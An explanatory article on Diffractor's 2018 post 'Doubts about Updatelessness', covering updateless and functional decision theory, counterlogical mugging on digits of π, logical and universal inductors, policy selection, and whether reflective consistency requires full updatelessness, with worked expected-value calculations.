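# Diffractor's "Doubts about Updatelessness" and objections to updateless decision theory

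## Updateless decision theory and bets on mathematical facts

Diffractor published "Doubts about Updatelessness" on 3 May 2018, describing it as mostly a write-up of a discussion with Abram Demski. It is a short technical post on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts. An updateless agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing it might observe. It picks the policy that looks best from an earlier state of belief and keeps to it whatever it later learns. Diffractor doubts that an agent can be fully updateless about mathematical facts, and thinks the usual argument that a stable agent must be fully updateless about them is weaker than it looks. Diffractor does not argue against updateless choice in the older, simpler case where the unknown fact is how a physical coin fell.

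### The bet with a coin

That older case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, Omega pays the agent, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the money when asked. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) sets the agent's payment at $100 and the prize at $10,000, while Diffractor uses $1 and $2.

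Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed the wrong way and Omega asks for the money, paying costs a dollar and gains nothing. If the agent gives credence p to the winning outcome, paying is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 dollars, which is positive only when p is above 1/3. An agent that revises its beliefs in the ordinary way starts at p = 1/2, drops to p = 0 when it sees the coin, and refuses. Nesov's stakes lower the break-even credence to 1/101 and raise the value of paying before the toss to 4,950 dollars, but the agent that has already seen the coin still refuses, because no prize is large enough to make paying worthwhile at p = 0.

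Nesov's setup rules out paying because of a contract or to protect a reputation, since the agent hears of the game only after the toss and the offer never comes again. One commenter defended paying by asking readers to imagine that the coin had fallen their way but Omega gave them nothing, because they would have refused to pay. Another proposed "No-mega", who rewards exactly the people who would refuse to pay Omega. A later commenter calculated that, for a prize of 10 and a payment of 1, committing to pay is the better policy as long as the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29. The case for paying therefore depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and an agent that began with odd enough beliefs should refuse.

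### Two theories that pay

In August 2009, Wei Dai proposed a general decision rule under which an agent pays in the counterfactual mugging. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) considers a program that has received an input and must return an output. The program treats the worlds it might be in as other programs, some of which call it as a subroutine, and works out how each would run for each output it could return. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, using its initial weights for all the worlds, including those its input seems to rule out. In the mugging, the world where Omega might pay therefore keeps its weight of one half, and whether Omega pays there depends on whether the program would pay when asked.

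This became updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai soon found a flaw in the first version, which optimises each action separately, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone shows the agent one side of a coin and offers it a choice of 10 or 20 dollars, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent using the first version may choose 10 dollars whichever side it sees, if it expects itself to. The repaired version chooses the whole policy at once, taking the π that maximises E[U | π] under the agent's prior beliefs, so the agent always gets 20 dollars.

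Functional decision theory (FDT) is a close relative, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell the agent to regard its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would turn out best. Whatever else computes that function, such as a predictor's model of the agent, has to change along with it, just as two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe have to agree about 6288 + 1048. In symbols:

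FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of logical and causal dependencies, x is the agent's observations, and V is the value of the outcome. The "do" stands for an intervention that sets the function's output to a, carries the change along the arrows of G, and holds everything else fixed. The agent uses its observations only as an input to the function and does not condition P on them. FDT should therefore pay in counterfactual mugging too, provided that P dates from before the toss.

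FDT and UDT differ in how the agent is to imagine its own function returning a different output. FDT uses the graph G, which someone has to supply, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. According to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong, Dai would rather use ordinary conditioning, with a probability distribution that includes uncertainty about mathematics. An older version of the LessWrong entry also lists as a difference that FDT lacks Dai's repair and chooses actions one at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the version they prefer chooses among policies. Neither theory explains how to construct what it needs, whether the graph or the distribution. Dai's 2009 post assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and marks it as an open problem, and Diffractor's doubts arise from this gap.

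The standard argument for updatelessness appeals to reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding. If an ordinary expected utility maximiser could turn itself into an agent that pays, the day before the toss, it would do so, because paying is then worth 0.5 dollars and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that would refuse after the toss therefore has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand, which an updateless agent does not have.

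### From a coin to a digit of π

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of π. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and asks for 100 dollars because 8 is even. It adds that it would have paid 10,000 dollars if the digit had been odd and it had predicted that you would pay for an even digit. Diffractor calls such problems counterlogical mugging and uses a distant binary digit, so that the "coin" is a 0 or a 1. Omega's prediction now involves a counterlogical, which is a supposition that a mathematical fact is different from what it actually is. Diffractor first argues that such suppositions have no clean meaning.

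The odds also need explaining, because the digits of π aren't random. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will print. Someone may not know the program's input, perhaps because it came from an unseen coin toss, and then thinking won't help. Or they may know the program and the input but not have done the calculation, such as finding the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, in which case they can resolve the uncertainty by thinking alone. An agent with limited computing power can reasonably hold even odds on that parity now and be certain of it in an hour, without having observed anything new.

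Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Any true statement about π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the distant digit as of the sum. To fix this, Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them day by day. A logical inductor works like a market. Each sentence has a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Traders buy and sell using strategies computable in polynomial time, while a slow process of deduction outputs theorems. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

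That condition has many consequences. If the price of a sentence stayed different from the price of its double negation, a simple trader could keep buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one until the gap closed. If the late decimal digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to settle near 10 cents for large n, because a trader could exploit any lasting departure. The guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the bounds on how soon they take hold are poor.

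With this machinery, the mugging looks much as it did with the coin. At an early stage, the price of the winning digit is near 50 cents, above the break-even credence of 1/3, and a policy of paying looks good. At a late stage, the agent has computed the digit. If Omega is asking for payment, the price has gone to zero, and paying looks like losing a dollar for nothing. The agent will keep paying only if it is logically updateless, meaning updateless about the results of its own computations as well as about what it sees.

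One way to achieve this might be to keep theorems out of the agent's starting beliefs. Garrabrant proposed universal inductors with this in mind. *Universal inductors* defines a universal inductor as a logical inductor that receives no theorems. At every stage, its beliefs form a proper probability distribution over infinite strings of bits, whereas an ordinary logical inductor's beliefs become fully coherent only in the limit. In the construction given in *What are universal inductors again*, every bit beyond the furthest one any trader has considered so far gets even odds. To reason about a theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, one assigns its sentences to bits and conditions on the bits that stand for proven theorems. The hope was that an agent could choose its policy using the distribution from before any of this conditioning.

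Withholding theorems from a universal inductor does not keep it uncertain about a digit of π, though stopping it early does. Without theorems, the inductor is uncertain about which theory it is dealing with, which is different from being uncertain about what a computation will return. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why the digits remain predictable. The digits of π form a very simple string because a short program can print them, whereas a string that matches π for a long way and then departs from it is much more complicated. A powerful universal inductor that has seen enough of the opening digits will therefore expect the rest to follow π, even if it has been given no theorems of arithmetic.

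### Policy selection

Policy selection, which Demski (2017) set out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, is based on stopping early. Suppose the agent has time to run a logical inductor to stage n. It first runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n), and uses the prices there to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list of candidates. Each policy is a program that takes the prices at stage n as input and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, runs the inductor on to stage n, feeds the new prices to that policy, and takes the action it returns. The list of candidates has to grow slowly as n increases, because with too many candidates the agent would tend to pick one whose utility it had overestimated from the early prices.

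Suppose Omega's digit is too hard to settle by stage f(n). The early prices give even odds, so the policy "pay regardless of the later prices" has an expected value of 0.5 dollars, while refusing is worth nothing. The agent commits to paying, and it pays even though it knows by stage n that it has lost. If the digit can be settled by stage f(n) and the agent has lost, paying is already worth −1 dollar when the agent picks its policy, so it refuses.

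The agent can still use its later knowledge. For a plain bet on the same digit, with no predictor involved, the best policy as judged from stage f(n) is to wait for the prices at stage n and bet accordingly. The agent chooses at the early stage how it will use its later knowledge, and ignoring that knowledge is only one option.

A commenter asked Diffractor what the post meant by contrasting updatelessness "in full generality" with the partial version that policy selection attains. The difference follows from how policy selection works. A fully updateless agent would set aside the result of every computation, however easy, while policy selection sets aside only results that stage f(n) cannot reach. A reply under Demski's post calls it "mostly updateless" for that reason, with the degree depending on f. Demski acknowledged that policy selection is a dirty trick and offers no guidance on choosing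 f.

### Who collects the gains

Diffractor's post adopts a distinction from *Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski, February 2018), which separates problems by who benefits from the updateless choice. The first kind is easiest to see in Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone. In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing.

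This knowledge hurts the agent if it decides from its latest beliefs. Whatever the box contains, taking both brings 1,000 dollars more, so the agent takes both. The predictor, though weaker, can learn that the agent will do this, and it leaves the box empty. If the agent instead uses policy selection, f(n) can be set early enough that the predictor can follow the choice of policy and the agent cannot yet foresee the prediction. At that stage, a policy of taking one box predictably leads to a full box, so the agent adopts it and gets the million dollars.

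Demski calls such cases all-upside because the gains go to the agent that makes the choice. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside because the gains go to other possible selves that the paying agent no longer believes in, and whether the policy was good depends entirely on the prior. One commenter thought that the gains go to different possible selves in both cases, and that the difference is that the mugged agent exists whatever it does, while the agent facing a full box would not have been there if it were the sort to take both. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, the agent rules out possibilities in a way that is a definite improvement however the probabilities shift, while in a mixed-upside case it takes a gamble.

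Unlike a coin flip, a bet on a digit of π has no agreed odds, because the odds depend on how long the agent had been thinking when it fixed them. In the discussion under that post, Demski already suspected that mixed-upside updatelessness "falls apart" for such bets. Another commenter had insisted that reflective consistency forces an agent to be fully updateless, and that theories without it are a waste of time. Demski answered that the right theory might have to achieve reflective consistency without full updatelessness in mixed-upside cases, or else give up reflective consistency and achieve whatever made it attractive in another way. Diffractor's post followed less than three months later.

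## Whether an agent can reason about false mathematics

Diffractor's first argument concerns an agent that can already work out the digit. To run a counterlogical mugging on this agent, Omega has to determine what the agent would do if the digit were different. Diffractor argues that this question has no definite answer for an agent built on a universal inductor.

The agent in the post uses P∞, the distribution that a universal inductor's beliefs approach as it runs forever. The agent has seen the first n binary digits of π and faces a bet on a much later digit, at position m. If that digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for 1 dollar. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent 2 dollars, provided the agent would have paid when shown a 0.

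### Why the inductor can predict the digit

Diffractor gives the reason in one sentence, and the mathematics here is a reconstruction. Let w_n be the total probability P∞ gives to strings that begin with the first n digits of π. As n grows, w_n never rises, because each further digit can only rule strings out, but it cannot approach zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ gives every finite string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that a universal semimeasure gives it, and *Universal inductors* notes that this also holds for universal inductors. A universal semimeasure is an idealised predictor that spreads its weight over all computer programs, with more on short ones. Since a short program prints π forever, w_n has a limit w greater than zero, which is the probability of the entire expansion.

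Once the agent has seen n digits, its probability that all the digits from there to position m will match π is

w_m / w_n ≥ w / w_n

and the right-hand side tends to 1 as n grows. The position m does not appear on the right, so choosing a more distant digit doesn't help Omega. If w is 0.00099 and w_n has fallen to 0.001, the agent is at least 99% sure of every later digit at once. It also can't be surprised very often along the way. With w equal to 2⁻²⁰, it can give the true next digit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, because each such occasion at least halves w_n.

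An earlier attempt to build an updateless agent from universal inductors had failed for this reason. One part of the agent produced logical facts, and another chose a policy for using them. The second part grouped the infinite strings by the policy it would choose in each, averaged the utility within each group, and took the policy with the highest average. Diffractor considers what such an agent would earn and calls that the best outcome.

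If the agent's credence in the winning digit is 0.99, a policy of paying is worth 2 × 0.99 − 0.01 = 1.97 dollars, so the agent adopts it. If its credence is 0.01, the policy is worth −0.97 dollars, so the agent refuses. It collects 2 dollars when the digit is 1 and loses nothing when the digit is 0. If half the bets are on winning digits, the agent averages about 1 dollar a bet, while an agent that always pays averages 0.5. The promise to pay costs almost nothing, because it applies only if Omega shows the agent a 0 where the agent has calculated a 1. An agent in that position can infer that it is inside Omega's supposition.

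One commenter objected that a logical inductor cannot predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that counterlogical mugging was always about questions the agent can't settle in advance. The objection is mathematically compatible with Diffractor's argument, because P∞ is a limit that no agent reaches in finite time, and at an early stage the price of a hard digit can still be near 50 cents. But the commenter describes the problem correctly. An agent that is 99% sure of the digit isn't facing anything like a fair coin, and Diffractor's calculation leaves open what an agent should do while the odds are still even.

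### Changing one digit

The agent's success also depends on its calculation still giving a 1 when Omega supposes that the digit is 0. Diffractor raises the objection that if the digit were 0, the calculation would give 0 as well, and the agent would notice nothing wrong. A contributor to the discussion in *In defense of open minded UDT* similarly expects that if the digit is assumed to be even, the agent will eventually discover that it is even.

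Diffractor replies that a universal inductor is very hard to fool in this way, because its traders use every pattern that a polynomial-time program can find. Some compute π by well-known algorithms, and others by algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Others approximate the digits by random sampling, or check themselves constantly and return an error if anyone has tampered with a bit. A group of traders could push the price of an obscure sentence to a value that encodes digits of π, for another trader to read off. To make all of them agree on a false digit, Omega would have to falsify whatever their methods depend on, then whatever that depends on, until it had falsified all of mathematics. Diffractor compares this to asking what a program that uses the singular-value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, would output if matrices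 had no such decomposition.

This argument is good against changing the digit and leaving everything else alone, but weaker against a rule that picks out which consequences of the false digit are relevant. In another discussion of the same problem, commenters proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. Suppose the millionth digit of π is odd. Then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, since a false premise implies anything. But the first may have a short proof directly from the agent's code, while any proof of the second must include a calculation of the digit. Omega would then treat the agent as one that pays. When someone asked why an agent should lose out if the digit were easy to compute, the reply was that a digit can serve as a coin only if computing it is harder than proving simple facts about the agent. This is close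 to the condition Diffractor's commenter insisted on.

Omega might instead alter only the most obvious calculations of π. Diffractor imagines two inductors facing this when the true digit is 1. Most of the money in inductor A belongs to traders whose calculations are too obscure for Omega to find, while most of the money in inductor B belongs to traders whose results Omega changes. Inside the supposition, A still expects a 1, so it concludes from the 0 that the situation is unreal, and pays. B now expects a 0, so it sees a losing bet and refuses. Omega therefore rewards A and gives B nothing, although the two could have the same beliefs and behave alike in the real world.

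Diffractor concludes that the problem is unfair and that "counterlogicals don't exist". Yudkowsky and Soares give the first claim some support. They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Omega's treatment of A and B depends on how they compute, so it fails this test. The test is unfinished, as they point out. A game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular agent responds only to actions, yet that agent always loses. The claim that counterlogicals don't exist goes beyond the example, which shows only that one crude way of constructing the false world gives arbitrary results. A different construction might not.

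Diffractor adds that an agent that knows both the digit and Omega's method of alteration could rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs show signs of tampering. This works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. Omega might instead reason that if the digit had been 0, the agent would have found out before the game and rewritten itself to refuse. In that case the agent gets nothing, even though the digit is 1.

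A few months earlier, in the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski had considered an Omega that edits beliefs. A commenter imagined an Omega that asks for 1 dollar and claims that it would have paid 100 dollars if the second prime number were 4. The commenter suggested that the agent judge such an offer by asking how Omega came to choose that fact. Demski answered that the agent should use its own prior, since otherwise it would give up 10 dollars to gain a million in a world it had always thought incredibly unlikely, merely because Omega thought that world likely. Demski considered the problem fair if Omega copies the agent and shows the copy evidence that the agent expects it might see, but unfair if Omega gives the copy a completely different prior. In Demski's view, doing badly on the unfair problem does not show a flaw in how the agent decides.

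That line separates the two kinds of counterlogical mugging better than Diffractor's general conclusion does. An agent that hasn't yet worked out the digit thinks it might see either a 0 or a 1, so a simulation in which it sees either one is fair. If the agent is already sure the digit is 1, Omega has to tamper with its beliefs. Diffractor closes with a comparison of the second kind, saying that you probably can't control what a version of yourself would do if someone had convinced it that the moon was about to hit the Earth.

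### A mugging with no false calculation

Another of Diffractor's commenters constructed a case without tampering. Suppose that no one with 10⁵ steps of computation can learn anything about the parity of the 10¹⁰th digit of π, and that anyone with 10¹⁰⁰ steps can compute the digit. Everyone has 10⁵ steps now and will have 10¹⁰⁰ later. Omega now sets p equal to its probability that the agent will later pay 1 dollar, given that the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega pays the agent 10 dollars with probability p. If the digit is odd, the agent may pay Omega 1 dollar.

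If Omega is sure that the agent will pay, p is 1, and at even odds the arrangement is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 dollars to the agent in advance. An agent that Omega expects to refuse gets nothing. Omega makes an ordinary conditional forecast before it knows whether the digit is odd or even, so it never has to imagine false mathematics. The commenter notes that Omega could be a logical inductor, or an ordinary agent whose goals make this the best value of p to choose. One example is a forecaster that loses points for inaccuracy whenever the digit is odd. Omega also has to predict an agent that will have vastly more computing power than it has now, but this is easy if the agent has visibly adopted a policy as simple as "pay if the digit is odd".

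This reply shows that counterlogical mugging doesn't always require spoofing. Diffractor's argument still applies to an Omega that waits until the agent knows the digit and then tries to work out what the agent would have done had the digit been different, but not to one that fixes its terms while nobody can work out the digit. Diffractor had allowed that policy selection or self-modification could handle sufficiently hard cases, "but not in a really principled way". In the commenter's case the principle is fairly clear: the agent should choose its policy from the same state of knowledge in which Omega fixes p.

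The case also tests Diffractor's closing claim, that problems of logical updatelessness have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds. When the digit is even, control of the predictor explains the agent's gain, because the agent's policy raised p and p earned it 10 dollars. When the digit is odd, the policy still determines p, but p is now worthless, so controlling the predictor gives the agent no reason to hand over the dollar. The agent can justify doing so only by the weight it gave to an even digit before it knew the digit, or by a commitment it made at that time.

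*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related case where an agent knows a random bit b and a much more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent can take 5 or 10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward R, provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 when b is 0. Always taking the 10 is worth 10. Taking the 10 when b is 1 and the 5 when b is 0 is worth ½(10 + R) + ½ × 5 = 7.5 + R/2, which is better if R is more than 5. An agent based on a logical inductor fails to learn this policy. When b is 1, it can't control what it would have done if b were 0, and when b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff. The post compares this to poker, where a player with a weak hand has to play in a way that protects the strong hands they might have held. The bits in this case are sentences that the axioms of arithmetic leave undecided, so both values are consistent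 and nobody has to suppose that a calculation has a false result. Even if counterlogicals were rejected, an agent that learns as a logical inductor does would therefore still need some kind of updateless choice.

### Knowing that a digit is hard

The no-spoofing case stipulates that the digit is out of reach. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* had described a model in which the agent's problem is that it can't know this. The agent searches through short proofs, and the predictor searches through medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent completely. Only a long proof can settle whether the coin is true. If the coin is true and the agent pays, the agent loses 100. If the coin is false, the agent receives 10,000, provided that the predictor has found a medium-length proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of each action's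 payoff under each value of the coin, adds the two payoffs for each action, and takes the action with the higher total.

A short proof shows that paying yields −100 + 10,000 = 9,900. Refusing could do better only if the predictor proved "if the coin is true, the agent pays" about an agent that refuses. But the predictor can also prove that this agent refuses, and the two proofs together would make a medium-length proof that the coin is false. In this model, no proof of that length can settle the coin, so the agent pays.

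We can use this reasoning but the agent can't, because as far as it can tell, the coin might have a medium-length disproof. "If the coin is true, the agent pays" would then be provable about every agent, and the predictor would reward them all. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that no medium-length proof leads to a contradiction, which short proofs can't do. It pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. The commenter considered this the main problem with logical coins and expected it to persist with logical induction.

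Demski replied that an agent might reasonably guess that a coin is hard, from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers rely on. If it can't, it is right to give some probability to the predictor solving the coin. The model supports Demski's reply. Suppose the agent gives the coin even odds and, whatever the coin's value, gives probability h that the predictor can settle it. Paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. Refusing earns the prize only when the coin is false and the predictor can prove it, so it is worth 5,000h. Paying is better when h is below 0.99, so the agent needs only some doubt that the coin is easy. The commenter conceded that a logical inductor might quickly become confident that it is hard.

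### The counterlogicals in functional decision theory

Functional decision theory needs counterlogicals because an agent that follows it compares what would happen if its own function returned each possible output. The function has only one output for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its physical effects, is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider having the agent ask instead what would happen if it used a different function, but this doesn't help because the agent would still have to imagine that everyone predicting its actual function had predicted the other function's behaviour.

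Their defence is that an FDT agent doesn't need counterlogicals "in full generality". It needs to know how a prediction of its action would change if its function had a different output, not what follows from a false digit of π. Most of Diffractor's argument about traders therefore doesn't apply to FDT. A false digit of π would have to spread through the beliefs the agent reasons with, whereas an FDT agent keeps those beliefs, and the supposed output affects only what the graph G places downstream of it, such as the agent's act and a predictor's forecast. The agent can do this even when it is almost certain of its own output, as Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent is in Newcomb's problem.

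The difficulty of the partial lie carries over, because someone has to decide what goes into the graph. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's function in some encrypted or roundabout form, like the obscure traders in inductor A. If the graph connects this computation to the agent's function, and the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes one. If the graph omits the connection, the agent takes both. Determining whether the predictor's computation counts as the same function is part of the open problem of finding such graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that causal-style graphs can represent such dependencies satisfactorily.

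*Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes the difficulty of reasoning about false mathematics as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that its account is wrong. In a passage quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians suppose false things in order to derive contradictions, and that anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, every outcome would follow from every output the agent didn't give, and the theory could not rank its options. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, accordingly says that a full specification of FDT needs "nontrivial" logical counterfactuals and a notion of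 similarity.

Another option is to replace counterlogicals with ordinary conditioning, which Dai preferred for UDT. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* points out that FDT can use it too, so that the agent asks how likely each outcome is given that its algorithm selects a certain policy. This requires no impossible world while the agent is unsure of its own output. But the probabilities can be badly wrong for actions that the agent never takes. In an example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent chooses between 5 and 10 dollars and receives what it chooses. A trader with most of the market's money can bet that the agent would get less than 5 dollars if it took the 10. The agent then always takes the 5, which voids the bet, so the trader never loses money. The trader would lose money if the agent were made to take each action occasionally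 at random, but a random action may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, particularly if someone is predicting the agent. Suppose the agent gets a large reward for being predicted to take the 5, and the predictor can't tell when a random choice is coming. Whenever the agent takes the 10 at random, the prediction stays the same and the agent gets 5 dollars more. It learns to take the 10 and loses the larger reward.

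## Whether a stable agent must be updateless

In the second half of the post, Diffractor asks why anyone wanted agents to be updateless about bets on mathematical facts. The usual answer is reflective consistency. Diffractor explains it using a "caring measure", which weights each possible world by its probability and by what is at stake there.

Before an agent computes the digit, it gives equal weight to a world where the digit is 1 and a world where it is 0, although one of them is mathematically impossible. Once it has computed a 0, its later self gives the 1 world no weight. This causes no conflict in a plain bet, because the early self would also want to bet on the correct digit. In a counterlogical mugging, however, what the agent does in the 0 world determines whether Omega pays in the 1 world. The early self therefore favours paying in the 0 world. It can foresee that its later self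 will not pay, so it rewrites its later self if it can.

Diffractor doubts that an updateless agent's caring measure is fixed. An agent that doesn't yet know its own decision gives some probability to choosing each policy. When it considers one policy, it sets to zero the weight of every world where it chooses a different one, and scales up the rest. The measure therefore changes, though only once, and Diffractor finds this "hacky and inelegant".

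Dai (2009), in *Why and Why Not Bayesian Updating*, noted that an agent that has learned A can rank its options without dividing by the probability of A, because the same factor appears in every expected utility. But the agent does need to rescale when it compares policies by supposing each in turn, because the policies can have different probabilities. Suppose it expects to refuse with probability 0.9 and to pay with probability 0.1, and that refusing would be worth 5 dollars and paying 10. Without rescaling, refusing scores 4.5 and paying scores 1, so the agent would refuse mainly because it expected to. Diffractor is right that a single unchanging measure can't rank the policies correctly. But the early and late selves both rescale, and they still disagree about paying, because the late self has also dropped the world where Omega pays.

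### Looking before choosing a policy

Diffractor's more serious doubt is about how much the early self would want to change. In the post's example, the agent knows that a mugging is coming on the usual terms, where it receives 2 dollars if a bit is 1 and pays 1 dollar if the bit is 0. Before that, it can look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the mugging bit with probability 75%.

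An agent that always pays earns 0.5 dollars on average. A policy of paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 dollars if the auxiliary bit is 1, and 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 dollars if it is 0. An agent that looks at the auxiliary bit and adopts a policy of paying only if it is 1 earns ½ × 1.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.625 dollars on average. This agent is still updateless about the mugging bit, because it hands over the dollar if the auxiliary bit is 1 and the mugging bit turns out to be 0.

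Diffractor generalises this. Let x be the information that the agent can look at first, and y the information that the mugging turns on. A partial policy g assigns an action to each y. If the reward R depends only on g and y, then

Σₓ P(x) · max over g of E[R(g, y) | x] ≥ max over g of E[R(g, y)]

The left side is the expected value of choosing the best partial policy after learning x, and the right side is the expected value of choosing one before learning x. For each x, the policy that is best given x does at least as well as the policy that is best overall, so the average does too. This is the usual proof that free information can't lower expected utility, with partial policies in place of single actions.

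The early self therefore has no reason to stop its later self from updating on x. It could instead fix a policy covering both bits at the start and earn the same 0.625 dollars, but it would have to work out a response to every possible x. With 20 auxiliary bits, it would have to find over a million partial policies, while an agent that observes x first has to find only one.

### When looking first loses money

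The result relies on the reward not depending on what the agent would have done under a different x. When Omega predicts the agent's response to a mugging bit of 0, it must keep the auxiliary bit at its actual value. Diffractor notes that if Omega's counterfactual also sets the auxiliary bit to 0, the agent should choose its policy before looking, but the post gives no figures for this case.

On the same stakes, an agent that looks at the auxiliary bit before choosing earns nothing. If the bit is 1, Omega will judge the agent by what it would have done after a 0, so agreeing to pay can't bring a reward. If the bit is 0, a policy of paying is worth −0.25 dollars, as before. The agent therefore refuses in both cases, while an agent that always pays still earns an average of 0.5 dollars. Paying only when the auxiliary bit is 0 earns more, an average of 0.625 dollars, because it brings in 2 dollars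 whenever the mugging bit is 1 and costs 1 dollar with probability 3/8. An agent can profit from the auxiliary bit here, but it has to decide how to use the bit before seeing it.

The inequality also treats the probabilities of x as fixed, which excludes cases where the agent's policy affects what it sees. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An agent that looks and then decides takes both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor expects this and leaves the first box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that binds itself beforehand to take only the first box finds $1,000,000 in it.

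*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the same distinction using a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Omega asks for 10 dollars on heads and may pay 100 on tails, and the agent sees some demonstration flips first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, an updateless agent estimates the bias from those flips and refuses to pay when the estimated chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega pays with a probability that averages the agent's behaviour over all the flips it might have seen, the agent pays regardless of which flips it saw. At these stakes, updating gains little in the first case. Always paying averages 45 dollars, and even learning the bias exactly would add only about 45 cents.

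Dai's 2009 post had traced ordinary updating to a similar condition. It cites a paper by Paolo Ghirardato that gives seven axioms that hold exactly when an agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. One of them, Consequentialism, in effect requires an agent that has learned A to compare strategies only by what they do if A is true. Counterfactual mugging violates this, because what a strategy does on heads affects the payment on tails. In Diffractor's example, the axiom holds for the auxiliary bit but fails for the mugging bit.

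Diffractor concludes that an agent should update on every mathematical fact that Omega's counterlogical doesn't change before choosing its policy. If so, reflective consistency requires much less than full updatelessness. But the agent has to know which facts those are, and according to Diffractor's first argument, that depends on how the agent computes and how Omega alters its calculations. Diffractor also acknowledges that the proof uses classical probability and so doesn't strictly cover logical inductors. The proof requires the agent's early beliefs to equal the average of the beliefs it might hold after learning x, weighted by how likely it thinks each x is. A logical inductor that stops early isn't guaranteed to meet this condition.

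### Which wishes to self-modify count

The commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* who thought that reflective consistency forces full updatelessness based this on ordinary expected utility theory, under which an agent should accept an offer today to be turned into one that will pay tomorrow. Demski's reply left open both the possibility of a theory that is reflectively consistent without being fully updateless and the option of giving up reflective consistency.

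Later in that discussion, Demski suggested a narrower definition of inconsistency, under which an agent is inconsistent only if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. If Omega threatens everything an agent cares about unless it turns itself into agent X, the agent will probably do so, but this doesn't reveal a fault in how it decides. Nor does the definition require an agent to prepare for Omega spoofing its calculations. Computing a digit of π is normal operation, though, so an agent is still inconsistent if it foresees a mugging that depends on the digit and will refuse once it has done the calculation.

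The commenter's argument also doesn't show that a stable agent must be fully updateless. An agent that reasons causally will modify itself only to influence future predictions. Meacham considers a predictor that filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem before the agent was born. The agent's commitments can't affect what is in the boxes, so a causal decision theorist takes both and gets $1,000, even if it can bind itself. A causal agent that rewrites itself becomes updateless about predictions made after the rewrite but not about earlier ones, whereas Dai's theory uses the initial weights for both.

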